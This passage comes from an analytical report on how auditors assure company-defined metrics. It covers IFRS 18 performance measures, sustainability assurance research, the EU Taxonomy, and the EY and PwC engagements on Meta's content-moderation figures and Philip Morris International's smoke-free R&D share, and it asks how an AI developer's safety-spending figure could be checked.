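- A company that made an acquisition during the year calculates gross profit as if it had owned the business from the start.

Suppose the invented company adds €10 million for profit it believes it would have earned without a pandemic, raising its adjusted operating profit to €110 million. The reconciliation would still lead back to €80 million, with a separate line for the €10 million. A reader could remove that line, but neither the reader nor the auditor could check the amount, because the sales it assumes did not take place.

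The request contained several arguments for excluding such measures. One is that hypothetical amounts are not income or expenses, so a total that includes them cannot be a subtotal of income and expenses. Another is that a measure of events that did not happen cannot faithfully represent a company's performance. A less strict position would allow a hypothetical measure only if it faithfully represented performance independently of management's view.

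The staff rejected all three. They pointed out that IFRS 18 does not limit the subtotal to amounts recognised in the accounts. They also argued that "management's view of an aspect of the financial performance" must be read as a single phrase. On that reading, the information must faithfully represent how management sees performance, and the company does not have to show separately that management is right.

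According to the IFRS Foundation's *IFRIC Update June 2026* (2026), the Committee tentatively agreed. It also repeated the IASB's point, from its explanation of IFRS 18, that faithful representation does not indicate whether a measure is good or bad. So a company could meet the requirement with a measure that most investors would consider useless, as long as it described and calculated the measure properly.

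Excluding these measures would also have drawbacks. If IFRS 18 did not treat hypothetical profits as management-defined performance measures, companies could still publish them in press releases but would not have to explain or reconcile them in the audited notes. According to the request itself, readers could get less disclosure as a result. Disclosure Hub's *More on management-defined performance measures* (2026) suggests that having to include these figures in the financial statements might even dissuade some companies from calculating them. Cooper accepts that some measures are poor enough for investors to ignore, but does not think it possible or desirable to restrict them as critics want.

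The decision was not yet final when Cooper wrote on 11 October 2026. The comment period had closed on 9 September, and BDO's *September 2026 IFRIC agenda available* (2026) did not list the subject for the Committee's next meeting. The Committee still has to consider the comments and decide whether to finalise its conclusion. After that, the IASB can block publication if four or more members object, according to the IFRS Foundation (2026).

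### Why a spending figure falls outside IFRS 18

IFRS 18 excludes a total of what a company spent, even though it accepts a profit measure that includes sales the company never made. Under paragraph B116, a subtotal made up only of income or only of expenses does not count as a subtotal of income and expenses. Neither do financial ratios, cash flow measures or non-financial measures.

If an AI developer announced that it had spent $300 million on safety, the figure would not be a management-defined performance measure because it would consist only of expenses. The developer would not have to include it in the note, so IFRS 18 would not bring it into the audit.

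Reporting safety spending as a share of research spending would not change this. IFRS 18 covers the numerator or denominator of a ratio if that part would qualify by itself, but here both parts consist only of expenses. The green-energy share is not covered either, because it is not a financial measure.

RSM's *Documents issued during the quarter ended 31 December 2025* reports that the IASB was discussing whether to extend the rules to cash flow measures. Such an extension might eventually cover a figure like free cash flow, but it would not make a total of safety expenses a subtotal of income and expenses.

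The definition could still cover safety spending indirectly. If the developer regularly published "operating profit before safety spending" as a measure of its performance, that figure could qualify because it combines income and expenses. The reconciliation would then have to show safety spending as an adjustment, so the auditor would have to consider a number that would be outside the audit if the developer published it alone. In the United States, though, the same measure might fall under the SEC staff's objection to leaving out normal, recurring operating expenses.

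ESMA's guidelines are broader, because they do not require a measure to combine income and expenses. They could apply to a developer that was listed in the EU and published its safety spending in regulated information. If they did, the developer would have to reconcile the figure to its accounts, but this would not bring the figure into the audit. A developer without listed securities would generally be outside both the ESMA guidelines and Regulation G. It could choose to reconcile its safety spending to the research and development expense in its accounts, but none of these rules would require it to.

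### Whether the label is fair

A reconciliation shows how large an adjustment is, but not whether the company has described it fairly. The invented company's table shows that it removed €12 million of restructuring costs, but readers cannot tell from it whether those costs were exceptional or included redundancies that the company would have made in a normal year.

Cooper (2020), in *Disaggregation is key to understanding performance*, welcomed the plan to include companies' own measures in audited accounts, but argued for banning labels such as "underlying", "core" and "recurring". Under his proposal, a company could still publish a profit figure that excludes restructuring costs, but the label would have to name what was excluded. "Operating profit before restructuring costs" would do this without implying anything about whether those costs will return.

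Neither the regulators nor the IASB went that far. Item 10(e) applies its two-year test to the word "non-recurring", ESMA warns against mislabelling, and IFRS 18 requires labels that do not mislead. Under each rule, someone must still decide whether a particular label is fair.

A series of reconciliations can help readers check claims about timing. If the company removes €12 million of "exceptional" restructuring costs this year, after removing €10 million last year and €11 million the year before, readers can see that the costs keep returning without knowing anything about the restructuring itself.

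Claims about purpose are harder to check this way. If a developer reported $300 million of safety spending every year and reconciled it to its research expense, readers would learn what share of that expense it had labelled as safety, but not whether the work made its systems safer or whether it would have done the same work anyway to make its products more reliable. To test the label, someone would have to compare the projects, staff time and computing behind the figure with a definition precise enough to exclude some of them.

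## The case that the company ends up choosing the answer

Some critics of assurance think publishing the definition doesn't solve the main problem, which is that the company chose it. Most of their evidence comes from sustainability reporting, where researchers have analysed practitioners' published reports, usually called assurance statements, going back to the early 1990s.

### The argument

Critics first point out that the company writes the rule. For the invented company, the two choices that matter most are whether renewable certificates count as green and whether the figure covers the leased offices. The table shows the company's green share under each combination, using the corrected data.

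| | Certificates count | Certificates don't count |
|---|---|---|
| All sites | 70% | 40% |
| Leased offices left out | 78% | 44% |

If the basis of preparation explained these choices clearly, a practitioner could plausibly accept any of the four definitions. By choosing among them, the company can change its result by up to 38 percentage points before anyone checks the meter readings, compared with five points for the certificate error that the practitioner caught.

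The company also selects the practitioner and pays the fee. A practitioner who rejects the definition may lose the work, and the company can then approach another firm. Companies pay their financial auditors too, but accounting rules and company law determine most of what those auditors examine.

When assurance is voluntary, the company also helps decide what the practitioner examines. Farooq, an accounting researcher, contrasts heavily regulated financial audits with voluntary sustainability assurance, in which practitioners and the company's reporting managers decide the scope and objectives together. The invented company could ask for assurance on its green share but not on its total electricity use, even if that total had doubled.

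The practitioner then traces certificates, adds up meter readings and confirms that the 70% figure follows from the note. Critics can accept that these checks catch real errors, but they object that the company settled the contestable question, whether certificates should count at all, before the checking began.

Defenders reply that this leaves out the suitability test, which the definition must pass first. Critics must therefore also show that in practice the test seldom stops a company from using the definition it wants, which is the hardest part of their argument to prove.

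### What researchers found in assurance statements

Ball, Owen and Gray (2000), in *External transparency or internal capture?*, analysed verifiers' statements in environmental reports short-listed during the first seven years (from 1991/92) of awards run by the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA). They assessed how independent the verifiers were, how rigorous their work was, and whether the statements dealt meaningfully with environmental performance.

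Ball and colleagues found much evidence that companies controlled the assurance process. The statements focused on environmental management systems at the expense of performance. For example, a statement might confirm that a factory has a procedure for recording chemical spills without covering how much it spilled. Ball and colleagues called this a "managerial turn" and contrasted it with a commitment to openness towards outsiders. Later researchers often use "managerial capture" to mean management's control over an assurance process that is supposed to serve other people.

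O'Dwyer and Owen (2005), in *Assurance Statement Practice in Environmental, Social and Sustainability Reporting*, examined assurance statements from reports short-listed for ACCA's 2002 UK and European awards and compared them with then-recent assurance guidelines from three organisations. One was the Global Reporting Initiative, which writes widely used sustainability reporting standards. They again found a large degree of management control. Practitioners were reluctant to address their statements to particular groups of stakeholders, such as employees or local residents, and these groups generally took no part in the assurance.

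Hiring consultants instead of accountants did not clearly help. O'Dwyer and Owen found that accountants mostly took a cautious, limited approach and gave low levels of assurance. Consultants evaluated more and appeared to give higher assurance, but also focused on helping the company with its strategy, which could compromise their independence.

Newer studies report similar weaknesses. Boiral and Heras-Saizarbitoria (2020), in *Sustainability reporting assurance*, analysed 337 assured sustainability reports and concluded that the assurance statements did not show material, substantial and credible verification. Sitompul, Nair and colleagues (2025) found that assurance in Singapore was mostly limited or moderate, with repetitive wording and little disclosure of scope or procedures.

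All four studies analysed what practitioners wrote, which is an imperfect guide to what they did. A short, repetitive statement could reflect either careless work or a poor summary of careful work. The two older studies also predate ISAE 3000, whose first version took effect in 2005, so they can't show how practitioners apply its suitability test. Award short-lists probably favour better reports, which suggests ordinary reports of the time were no stronger, but neither study tested this.

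In the doctoral thesis *Assurance in corporate sustainability reporting in the United Kingdom*, Pinilla-Urzola (2011) found through interviews that managers saw assurance as serving the organisation and its shareholders ahead of other stakeholders. For *How sustainability assurance engagement scopes are determined, and its impact on capture*, Farooq and de Villiers (2020) interviewed reporting managers and assurance providers in Australia and New Zealand. They found that providers offer new clients flexible scopes and "pre-assurance", which resembles a readiness assessment.

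Farooq and de Villiers also found that assurance seems to add less value over time. They link this to changes in the scope of the work and to risks to the provider's independence and assurance quality. Their evidence supports the premise about scope better than the statement studies do, because it comes from people who negotiated the engagements. It does not show how often a practitioner accepted a definition that should have failed.

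### Making things auditable

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, offered a broader explanation in his 1997 book *The Audit Society*. Auditors need evidence they can check, so organisations that want to pass an audit adapt their records and procedures to supply it. The auditor may then check the organisation's controls instead of the activity they are meant to control. Ball and colleagues found this pattern in environmental reports.

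The same pressure can affect a definition. Each of the invented company's certificates has a date, a quantity and an owner, so a practitioner can count them easily. No document shows whether buying them caused anyone to build another wind farm. A company that wants an assured figure therefore has a reason to define green power by certificates, even if its customers care more about new wind farms. Under the suitability test, the practitioner should ask whether such a figure is relevant to users, but that is much harder to establish than whether the certificates exist.

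In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) discusses three weaknesses that critics found in his thesis. It relied heavily on the United Kingdom. It tended to "sample on the dependent variable", which means picking cases where auditing had the predicted effects without searching equally hard for cases where it did not. It also lacked a theory of the mechanism that makes these effects persist and change. Power says a model developed more than 20 years later helps to supply one. The thesis therefore explains how assurance could distort a company's choice of measure, but provides little evidence of how often that happens.

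### Uneven use of the test in South Africa

South Africa's audit regulator, the Independent Regulatory Board for Auditors (IRBA), provides more direct evidence about the suitability test. The test is one of the preconditions for accepting an engagement, which the IAASB expanded and moved into the requirements of ISAE 3000 when it revised the standard. IRBA's *Sustainability Assurance Engagement Concepts* (2017), a draft for public comment, reported feedback from practitioners that the acceptance phase "is challenging and is applied inconsistently in practice".

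That is a summary of what practitioners told the regulator, not a count of cases, but practitioners are the people who apply the test. The problem also arose outside South Africa. In a 2016 discussion paper, the IAASB listed ten challenges for assurance on newer kinds of reporting, and one was evaluating consistently whether criteria are suitable.

IRBA published its final guidance, *Sustainability Assurance Engagements*, in August 2018. It applies to reporting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2020, two years later than the draft had proposed, although practitioners could adopt it early. It adds no requirements to ISAE 3000, but gives practitioners a list of questions to guide the decision, such as whether the company understands how what it measures relates to users' needs, and whether it has written that understanding down. A "no" may indicate that a precondition is missing, but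 it does not automatically end the engagement.

IRBA also recommends separating scoping criteria from measurement criteria. Scoping criteria determine which figures the company reports and which of those the practitioner examines. Measurement criteria determine how the company calculates each figure. A practitioner who considered only the measurement criteria could approve a careful method for calculating the green share without asking why total electricity use was missing.

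The regulator agrees with the critics about much of the problem. Like the IAASB, it links company-written criteria to a higher risk of management bias. It also points out that sustainability data lack the built-in check of double-entry bookkeeping, which records every transaction in two places so that the totals must balance. If the invented company forgets a leased office, no mismatch in the totals will reveal the error.

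However, IRBA does not think bias necessarily prevents assurance. The practitioner should recognise the bias and judge whether it is within acceptable limits, for instance by considering whether users' needs informed the choice of information and whether the result would mislead them. Critics could object that, by IRBA's description, management and the board also identify the users and determine the purpose of the reporting. A company could therefore make a simple headline number easier to justify by describing its users as people who want one.

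The 2017 draft gives an example of where the limits might lie. A company new to sustainability reporting might cover only one of its operations because the others have no data systems. The engagement may still have a rational purpose if the company clearly discloses the omission and the reason for it, and the practitioner concludes that this meets users' needs. Once the other operations have working systems, leaving them out is unlikely to be acceptable. Under this approach, the invented company could leave out its leased offices while it installed meters there, but not indefinitely.

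### Refusals that nobody sees

The defenders' main answer to the critics is that practitioners can refuse an engagement, but outsiders can rarely tell whether they do. ISAE 3000 requires practitioners to report in writing on engagements they carry out, but not to disclose publicly those they decline. Practitioners also owe confidentiality to the companies they deal with. After a refusal, a company can drop the figure, publish it without assurance or hire someone else, without readers learning of the refusal.

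Suppose that in one country 100 companies ask for assurance on figures they defined themselves. Practitioners refuse 30, make 40 tighten their definitions, and accept the definitions of the other 30 unchanged. In a second country, 70 companies ask and practitioners accept every definition unchanged. Both countries end up with 70 clean reports, even though the second country's test was worthless.

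The four modified conclusions that IFAC found among 1,219 reports are compatible with either situation. The signed reports on figures from Meta, Philip Morris and Shell are too, because they show only what practitioners accepted. This uncertainty also limits what critics can conclude, since the lack of published refusals is not evidence that practitioners never refuse.

Defenders also argue that practitioners improve definitions in private, so a company may have fixed the worst problems before it publishes anything. The pre-assurance that Farooq and de Villiers describe is some evidence for the first part of this claim, because it gives the practitioner a chance to object early. But these early discussions could either improve a definition for readers or just help the company word its preferred definition so that it passes. An outsider would need the earlier drafts to tell which happened.

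### Taking the choice away from the company

The critics' remedy is for someone else to write the definition. That could be the intended users, a standards body or a legislature.

Involving users would address O'Dwyer and Owen's finding that stakeholders were mostly absent, and users' involvement in selecting criteria already counts as a good sign under ISAE 3000. But users want different things. IRBA notes that sustainability reports may have a much wider and more varied readership than financial statements. The invented company's customers might want certificates excluded, while a lender might care only about the cost of the electricity, so someone would still have to choose between them.

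The European Union took the choice away from companies by law. Its 2020 Taxonomy Regulation sets out which economic activities count as environmentally sustainable, and a 2021 regulation specifies how companies calculate the share of their capital expenditure that goes to those activities. This is a useful comparison because a safety spending metric would also sort spending by purpose.

The denominator is broadly everything the company added to its tangible and intangible assets during the year, before depreciation. The numerator covers spending on activities that meet the EU's criteria, and spending under a plan to expand those activities or bring others up to the criteria, normally within five years. It also includes certain smaller measures, such as energy-efficiency improvements. To qualify, an activity must contribute substantially to one of six environmental objectives, do no significant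 harm to the other five, and meet minimum safeguards, such as those on human rights. The EU's detailed technical criteria set out how the environmental tests apply to each activity.

Suppose a cement maker invests €100 million, including €60 million for a kiln that emits 10% less than the old one. By its own definition, the company might report that 60% of its investment was green. Under the EU's climate criteria, making grey cement clinker, the main ingredient of cement, qualifies only if it emits less than 0.722 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent per tonne of clinker. If the new kiln emits 0.75 tonnes, the €60 million doesn't count unless it belongs to a qualifying plan. Before the EU's rules, a reader who thought the 60% too generous could only disagree with the company's definition, but under those rules a practitioner could treat the figure as a misstatement.

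This certainty is expensive because the cement maker has to measure the kiln's emissions, assess its effects on water, pollution and wildlife, and assess the company's human rights procedures. It then has to do the same for its other activities. The European Commission published long sets of answers to companies' questions about the rules, and in July 2025, four years after adopting the reporting requirements, it adopted a simplified version. Companies may now skip the assessment for activities that together make up less than 10% of the relevant total. By the Commission's count, the changes cut the number of data points by 64% for non-financial companies and 89% for financial ones.

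The Taxonomy did not end the argument about what counts as green, either. In 2022, the EU added some gas and nuclear projects, subject to conditions, over strong objections from environmental groups. A reader who doesn't consider gas green now disagrees with a law instead of a company. This is better in one respect, because every company has to use the same definition and none can change it to make a bad year look better.

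Defenders of company-written criteria warn that lawmakers or a standards body may act too early and make a poor definition permanent. The Taxonomy partly supports them, because its rules were burdensome enough to need rewriting within a few years. But it also shows that lawmakers can rewrite such rules, and it does not show that companies' own definitions would have been better. The risk remains because established criteria are presumed suitable. If a law had declared that renewable certificates always count as green, a practitioner would have less reason to question the invented company's 70%, and the reader who believes the true figure is 40% would be in a weaker position.

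## What practitioners have signed in practice

Two companies have had accounting firms examine figures that resemble safety spending. Meta hired EY to examine its figures on harmful content. The tobacco company Philip Morris International (PMI) hired PwC to examine figures including the share of its research budget that goes to products other than cigarettes. Each company wrote its own definitions, faced critics who doubted its motives, and received a clean report.

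### Meta's five metrics

Since May 2018, Meta has published a Community Standards Enforcement Report on how it enforces its rules about what people may post. In August 2020, it promised an outside audit of the report's figures. Writing for Meta in *Independent Audit of Community Standards Enforcement Report Metrics*, Sarang (2020) said that no company should assess its own work. EY signed its report on 6 May 2022, and Meta published it in the *Report of Management on the Internal Controls over the Calculation and Reporting*.

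EY examined the figures for the last quarter of 2021. They covered 14 policy areas on Facebook and 12 on Instagram, such as hate speech, terrorist propaganda and the sale of drugs. There were five metrics, though Meta did not publish all five for every area:

- Prevalence is the estimated share of content views that showed violating content.
- Content actioned is the number of pieces of content that Meta removed, covered with a warning or otherwise acted on.
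- The proactive rate is the percentage of that content that Meta found before any user reported it.
- Appealed content is the number of pieces for which people asked Meta to reconsider its action.
- Restored content is the number of pieces that Meta put back or uncovered.

The table gives the Facebook figures for three of the policy areas.

| Policy area | Prevalence | Content actioned | Proactive rate | Appealed | Restored |
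|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.02% to 0.03% | 17.4 million | 95.9% | 769,800 | 293,000 |
| Bullying and harassment | 0.11% to 0.12% | 8.2 million | 58.8% | 799,400 | 363,900 |
| Spam | Not published | 1.2 billion | 99.6% | 21,600 | 54.1 million |

EY gave reasonable assurance under the AICPA's attestation standards, whereas almost all sustainability assurance at large US companies is limited. Meta's management claimed that the company had suitable controls over how it prepared the figures and that it had calculated them according to its criteria. EY's opinion was that both claims were fairly stated in all material respects.

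### What EY did not check

EY gave no assurance on Meta's enforcement policies, or on how the company identified, labelled and acted on violating content under those policies. This matters most for prevalence, because Meta calculates it by sampling content views and having human reviewers label which ones showed violating content. At least two people review each item, and a third decides if they disagree.

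Suppose reviewers look at 10,000 randomly chosen views and label three of them as hate speech, so prevalence is 0.03%. If Meta then relaxes its policy and one of the three posts becomes acceptable, prevalence falls to 0.02%, although users saw the same posts. Prevalence would also fall to 0.02% if reviewers wrongly passed one of the posts. EY could find the calculation correct in each case. Similarly, a practitioner could check the sum of the meter readings behind the invented company's green-energy share but give no assurance on the meters.

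The exclusion is understandable, since EY would otherwise have had to judge posts in many languages against Meta's speech rules. But the excluded part of the process is where Meta has the most discretion.

The proactive rate can make Meta's detection look better than it is, even if every label is right. Its denominator is the content Meta acted on, so violating posts that nobody caught do not lower the rate. A platform with 1,000 hateful posts could act on 100, having found 96 of those before any user did, and report a proactive rate of 96% while the other 900 stayed online. Meta nevertheless describes the rate as an indicator of how effectively it detects violations.

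Meta's counting rule also favours the company. If a user reports a Facebook page and Meta finds a violating post while reviewing the page, Meta counts the post as proactively found unless someone had reported the post itself.

Meta also publishes prevalence for many of the same policy areas, and the 900 missed posts would show up there if people viewed them. A reader who looks at both metrics is harder to mislead than one who sees only the proactive rate. EY's report does not discuss whether the proactive rate is a relevant measure, or why EY considered any of Meta's definitions suitable.

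### Which document contained the criteria

It is hard to tell which definitions EY used. EY assessed the controls against an established framework from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), which Meta also uses for its financial reporting controls. For the metrics, EY referred to criteria "specified within the management's assertion", the signed statement in which Meta's managers make their claims.

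In that statement, Meta's managers say that the metrics criteria are in an appendix. The document's only appendix, Appendix A, describes how Meta calculates each metric. But EY wrote that Appendix A is additional information and "not part of Meta's Management Assertion". EY said it had not applied its procedures to the appendix and expressed no opinion on it.

This has at least three possible readings. The criteria might be the short descriptions of the metrics inside the management statement, with the appendix as background. EY might have used the appendix as its criteria and meant only that it had not verified the surrounding narrative. Or it might have used fuller documents, since Meta describes part of the appendix as a summary of material on its website.

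Meta's management statement describes content actioned as the number of pieces of content Meta acted on, but only the appendix explains what a "piece" is. Removing a Facebook post with four photos counts as five pieces, one for the post and one for each photo, while removing an Instagram post with four photos counts as one. Someone who had only the management statement's description could reasonably arrive at either number, so that description alone would probably not meet the requirement for reliable criteria.

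None of this shows that the figures were wrong, and it may just be careless drafting. EY presumably knew which counting rule it was testing. But the case for accepting company-written criteria depends on readers being able to see the definition on which the opinion is based. Here they can see a detailed definition, but EY states that it did not examine that definition.

### The academics who reviewed the choice of metrics

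Three years before EY's report, the Data Transparency Advisory Group had considered whether Meta was measuring the right things. Meta, then called Facebook, set up the group in 2018. It had seven academic members, with Tracey Meares and Tom Tyler of Yale as chairs. According to Princeton SPIA's *Facebook Data Transparency Advisory Group Releases Final Report* (2019), Facebook paid the members a fixed fee before they wrote their report, so that the payment could not depend on their conclusions.

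Plumb (2019) summarised the findings for Facebook in *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation*. The group considered Facebook's three published metrics at the time (prevalence, content actioned and proactive rate) reasonable and in line with best practice. It compared prevalence to the way police forces measure crime. But police also count victims, offenders and unreported crimes, and the group wanted Facebook to publish more measures of that kind.

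The group made 15 recommendations. Several called for additional metrics, such as how accurate Facebook's enforcement was and how often people disagreed with its decisions. Facebook added figures for appeals and restored content, which Plumb attributes partly to the group's feedback and partly to an internal review. Facebook rejected a few recommendations as unfeasible. When Meta released EY's report in 2022, it was still only promising to publish metrics on the accuracy of its enforcement decisions (Sarang, *Community Standards Enforcement Report Assessment Results*).

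In Meta's *Quarterly Integrity Update Press Call* (2022), Guy Rosen, the company's vice president of integrity, said that the academics had addressed whether Meta was asking the right questions, and EY whether its answers were correct. This fairly describes what the two groups published, but assurance standards do not fully separate these questions, because the suitability test also covers relevance. Rosen's one piece of evidence that the metrics were relevant was that Meta uses them internally.

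Neither the academics nor EY checked whether Facebook's content reviewers labelled posts accurately. According to Plumb, the academics found Facebook's system for auditing the accuracy of its content review well designed "if executed as described", but they were assessing only a description. EY excluded labelling from its assurance. The academics had also finished before Meta added Instagram to the enforcement report, so their judgement did not cover everything that EY later examined.

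Outside groups wanted more than either review provided. In *Unpacking Facebook’s Civil Rights Audit’s Second Report*, the Anti-Defamation League, a US civil rights organisation, called for externally verified figures on how prevalent hate was and whom it targeted. The metrics EY examined include hate speech prevalence but do not break it down by target.

### Philip Morris International's research spending

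PMI's figure is closer to safety spending because it sorts a research budget by purpose. PMI says it wants to replace cigarettes with what it calls smoke-free products, mainly IQOS, a device that heats tobacco without burning it. In 2017, it introduced five "Business Transformation Metrics" to measure this change, including the share of its research and development (R&D) spending that went to smoke-free products.

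Philip Morris International's *Communication on Progress 2016* (2017) defines the smoke-free share of the company's R&D spending in a short paragraph. Smoke-free spending includes clinical studies, new machinery, prototypes and tests of whether consumers accept a product. The company said the rest of its R&D, on cigarettes and other products that burn tobacco, was largely legal compliance work such as measuring tar and nicotine. By this definition, the smoke-free share was 70% in 2015 and 72% in 2016.

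PwC gave reasonable assurance on PMI's metrics under ISAE 3000 in a report dated 12 September 2017. The scope included the share itself and the company's commercial spending, revenue and shipment figures. PwC tested a sample of data from Switzerland, Japan and the United Kingdom, including whether PMI had correctly classified items as smoke-free. This went further than EY's work at Meta, where the equivalent step was labelling.

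Philip Morris International (PMI) did not publish all of the criteria. It printed PwC's report in full, where PwC states that the criteria are partly in the public document and partly in "internal financial reporting guidelines". A reader therefore can't tell how PMI treated a laboratory that worked on both cigarettes and IQOS, or whether it counted the salaries of managers who oversaw both.

PwC's report does not include the warning that ISAE 3000 requires for criteria with restricted access. PwC may have considered the published paragraph sufficient. It also concluded that the data gave "a fair picture of PMI's smoke-free products' performance", a broader claim than that PMI had followed its definition.

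### How the share reached 99%

By 2020, the share had risen to 99%. Philip Morris International (2021) announced that it had spent $495 million on R&D in 2020 and that nearly all of it was "dedicated to smoke-free products". The first two rows of the table below come from PMI's *Transparent reporting on progress*, part of its 2020 integrated report. The other two rows are calculated by multiplying those figures and are approximate because PMI rounds the share to a whole percentage.

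| | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total R&D, $ million | 429 | 453 | 383 | 465 | 495 |
| Smoke-free share | 72% | 74% | 92% | 98% | 99% |
| Smoke-free R&D, $ million | 309 | 335 | 352 | 456 | 490 |
| Other R&D, $ million | 120 | 118 | 31 | 9 | 5 |

Spending on smoke-free research grew by about $180 million in four years. But its share of total research spending rose most in 2018, when smoke-free spending grew by only about $17 million and other research spending fell by about $87 million. If other research spending had stayed at its 2017 level, the smoke-free share would have been 75% in 2018 instead of 92%.

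PMI may have stopped most of its research on cigarettes. It may also have moved compliance testing out of the R&D budget or reclassified shared projects as smoke-free, and either change would have raised the smoke-free share of R&D spending without changing any scientist's work. The company still shipped 654 billion cigarettes and other combustible products in 2020, only 23% fewer than in 2016, and presumably still had to measure their tar and nicotine. Yet its spending on research not classified as smoke-free had fallen by more than 90%.

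The footnotes do not explain the fall. One defines smoke-free products as heated tobacco units, devices and e-cigarettes. In another, PMI says it changed which jobs it counts as R&D positions after a reorganisation, so it has no comparable staff numbers for the years before 2018. PMI does not say whether the reorganisation also affected R&D spending. The 2017 and 2020 publications both give 72% for 2016, so PMI had not recalculated that figure to reflect any later change of definition.

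PwC also reported on the 2020 figures, including total R&D and the smoke-free share. The table marks the metrics PwC covered with an asterisk but does not give the level of assurance. The PwC reports on 2014 to 2016 and on 2020 therefore support the figures at either end of the rise, but neither covers 2018.

Some spending figures in the table have no asterisk. Philip Morris International (PMI) reports investing $8.1 billion in smoke-free products since 2008, a total that includes research, production capacity and commercial development. PwC's report does not cover this figure. The metrics without asterisks also include the number of patents, which rose every year, and the smoke-free share of direct supply-chain spending, which fell from 35% to 33%. This mix gives no clear sign that PMI had only favorable metrics assured.

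### What "smoke-free" research measures

The 99% is far higher than the other shares PMI published for 2020. Smoke-free products accounted for 76% of its marketing expenditure, 24% of its net revenues and 10% of its shipments. In 2024, they still brought in only 38.7% of net revenues, according to the *2024 PMI Integrated Report*. All these figures can be accurate, because established cigarettes need little new research but keep selling.

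A reader who saw only the research share could think PMI had almost left the cigarette business. The company deserves some credit for publishing the less flattering shares in the same table.

The purpose of the research is also open to dispute. Philip Morris International (PMI) presents smoke-free products as a way to reduce harm, but says in the same document that their profit margins are similar to or higher than those of cigarettes. Developing a machine to make heated tobacco units counts towards the R&D share even if the company's only motive is profit. Someone interested in health might count only the clinical and toxicological studies, not the machinery or consumer tests. PMI publishes how many clinical and toxicological studies it has completed, but the R&D share doesn't show what they cost.

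PMI's critics also object to the label. *Philip Morris International*, a page on Tobacco Tactics, a University of Bath website that monitors the tobacco industry, puts "smoke-free" in quotation marks and notes how often the phrase recurs in PMI's promotional material. In everyday use, the phrase describes places where nobody smokes, but PMI uses it for products that it acknowledges are addictive and not free of risk. The company's 2016 document also lists questions from sceptical outsiders, including whether its new vision was simply a distraction from the harm its main business causes. PwC's tests could show whether a product met PMI's definition of smoke-free, but not whether the name was fair.

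PMI later published more of its definitions. Tobacco Reporter's *PMI Publishes ESG Protocol* (2022) describes a separate document that explains the 19 metrics in the company's Sustainability Index. The index determines 30% of the performance-based share awards in PMI's long-term executive pay, so managers could gain from a flattering definition. Publishing the method makes it harder for them to change it unnoticed. However, the list of transformation metrics is longer, and the protocol may not have covered the research share.

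Readers and a company can understand a spending label differently, as a dispute over Shell shows. In February 2023, the campaign group Global Witness complained to the SEC that Shell had misled investors about its spending on renewable energy. Shell had reported that 12% of its capital expenditure in 2021 went to a division called Renewables and Energy Solutions. That division also dealt in gas, and Global Witness calculated that only about 1.5% of Shell's capital expenditure went to renewables such as wind and solar.

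Shell replied that it was confident its disclosures met the SEC's requirements. The SEC does not normally reveal how it handles a complaint unless it brings a case. A practitioner could have confirmed that the division received 12% of the spending, but that would not have resolved the argument, which was about what the division's name led investors to believe.

### Calculation, definition and comparability

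The evidence that assurance helps is strongest for calculation. EY recalculated figures and inspected records, and Sarang says Meta gave it access to dozens of employees. The controls EY assessed were fairly demanding, with Meta computing each metric at least twice on separate systems and investigating any difference above 0.1% before publication. PwC went beyond arithmetic and checked classification, because an item in the wrong category would have changed PMI's share.

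There is much less evidence that assurance restrained how either company defined its metrics. Neither EY nor PwC reported asking for a change, and the improvements at Meta that outsiders can trace came partly from the academics. Changes may also have happened in private, since EY had time to raise objections from May to September 2021, while Meta prepared for the examination and chose the framework for it.

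Comparisons over time are weaker still. When Meta first published hate speech prevalence on Facebook, in November 2020, the figure was 0.10% to 0.11%. By the quarter EY examined, it was 0.02% to 0.03%. EY's opinion covers only the later figure.

EY also noted that Meta changes its policies and methods from time to time, and that the effects appear in the quarter of the change. A lower figure could therefore partly reflect a change in policy or method. When Meta corrects an error, however, its policy is to adjust earlier quarters where feasible (*Getting better at measurement*, 2022).

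Meta continued to publish new figures every quarter, so a second examination would have helped. But a timeline in Meta's *10 Years of Transparency Reporting* (2023), published a year after the first examination was released, shows only that one. Philip Morris International has obtained assurance more often, and its *Integrated Report 2023* (2024) also contains an independent assurance report.

Comparing companies with each other would be harder than comparing one company with its own past. Suppose two tobacco companies each spend $490 million on smoke-free research and $100 million on testing cigarettes for regulators. One records the tests as research and reports that 83% of its research spending is smoke-free. The other records them as a manufacturing cost and reports 100%. Both could receive clean assurance reports if their published definitions allowed these treatments.

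## Do readers understand what the assurance covers?

Readers who saw only the two tobacco companies' figures, 83% and 100%, each with a clean assurance report, would probably think the second company had moved further away from cigarettes. They could work out why the figures differ by comparing the companies' definitions, but publishing those definitions protects readers only if they, or someone acting on their behalf, use them.

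Assurance gives readers a reason to trust a metric's arithmetic, but it may also lead them to think an accountant has endorsed the definition, and so not read it. Researchers call the difference between what users expect from assurance and what practitioners believe it provides an "expectation gap". Much of the evidence comes from experiments in which people read about an invented company and researchers vary a few details.

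### When an audit makes a poor measure look useful

*Auditing Non-GAAP Measures* (Anderson, Hobson and Sommerfeldt, 2021) came closest to testing whether readers mistake assurance for approval. People acting as investors saw a non-GAAP measure that was either useful for judging the company or so uninformative that they should have ignored it. In each case, the measure was either audited or unaudited.

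Participants used the informative measure whether or not it was audited, but relied on the less informative measure only when it was audited. Further analysis by Anderson and colleagues suggested that participants took the audit as a sign that the measure would be useful for their investment decisions. The researchers advise regulators to be cautious about requiring assurance on non-GAAP measures.

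So assurance can do harm even if the auditor makes no mistakes. This is a concern for IFRS 18, which brings company-defined profit measures into the audit without requiring the auditor to assess whether those measures are useful.

The result may apply less to work under ISAE 3000, because the suitability test should exclude the least informative measures. But refusals are rarely public, so outsiders can't tell how well the test does this.

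### How much confidence limited assurance deserves

Readers can also overestimate how much checking the practitioner did. *Managing Expectations* (Bhaskar, Hales and colleagues, 2025) compared 110 experienced auditors with 117 MBA students, who stood in for non-professional investors. All of them read about a fictional electronics manufacturer that had beaten its target for reducing water use. Some received a limited assurance report and others a reasonable assurance report. They then rated, from 1 to 11, how confident they were that the water disclosure was fairly stated, accurate and complete. The table shows their average ratings.

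| | Auditors | MBA students | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable assurance | 7.52 | 7.38 | −0.14 |
| Limited assurance | 5.80 | 6.49 | +0.69 |

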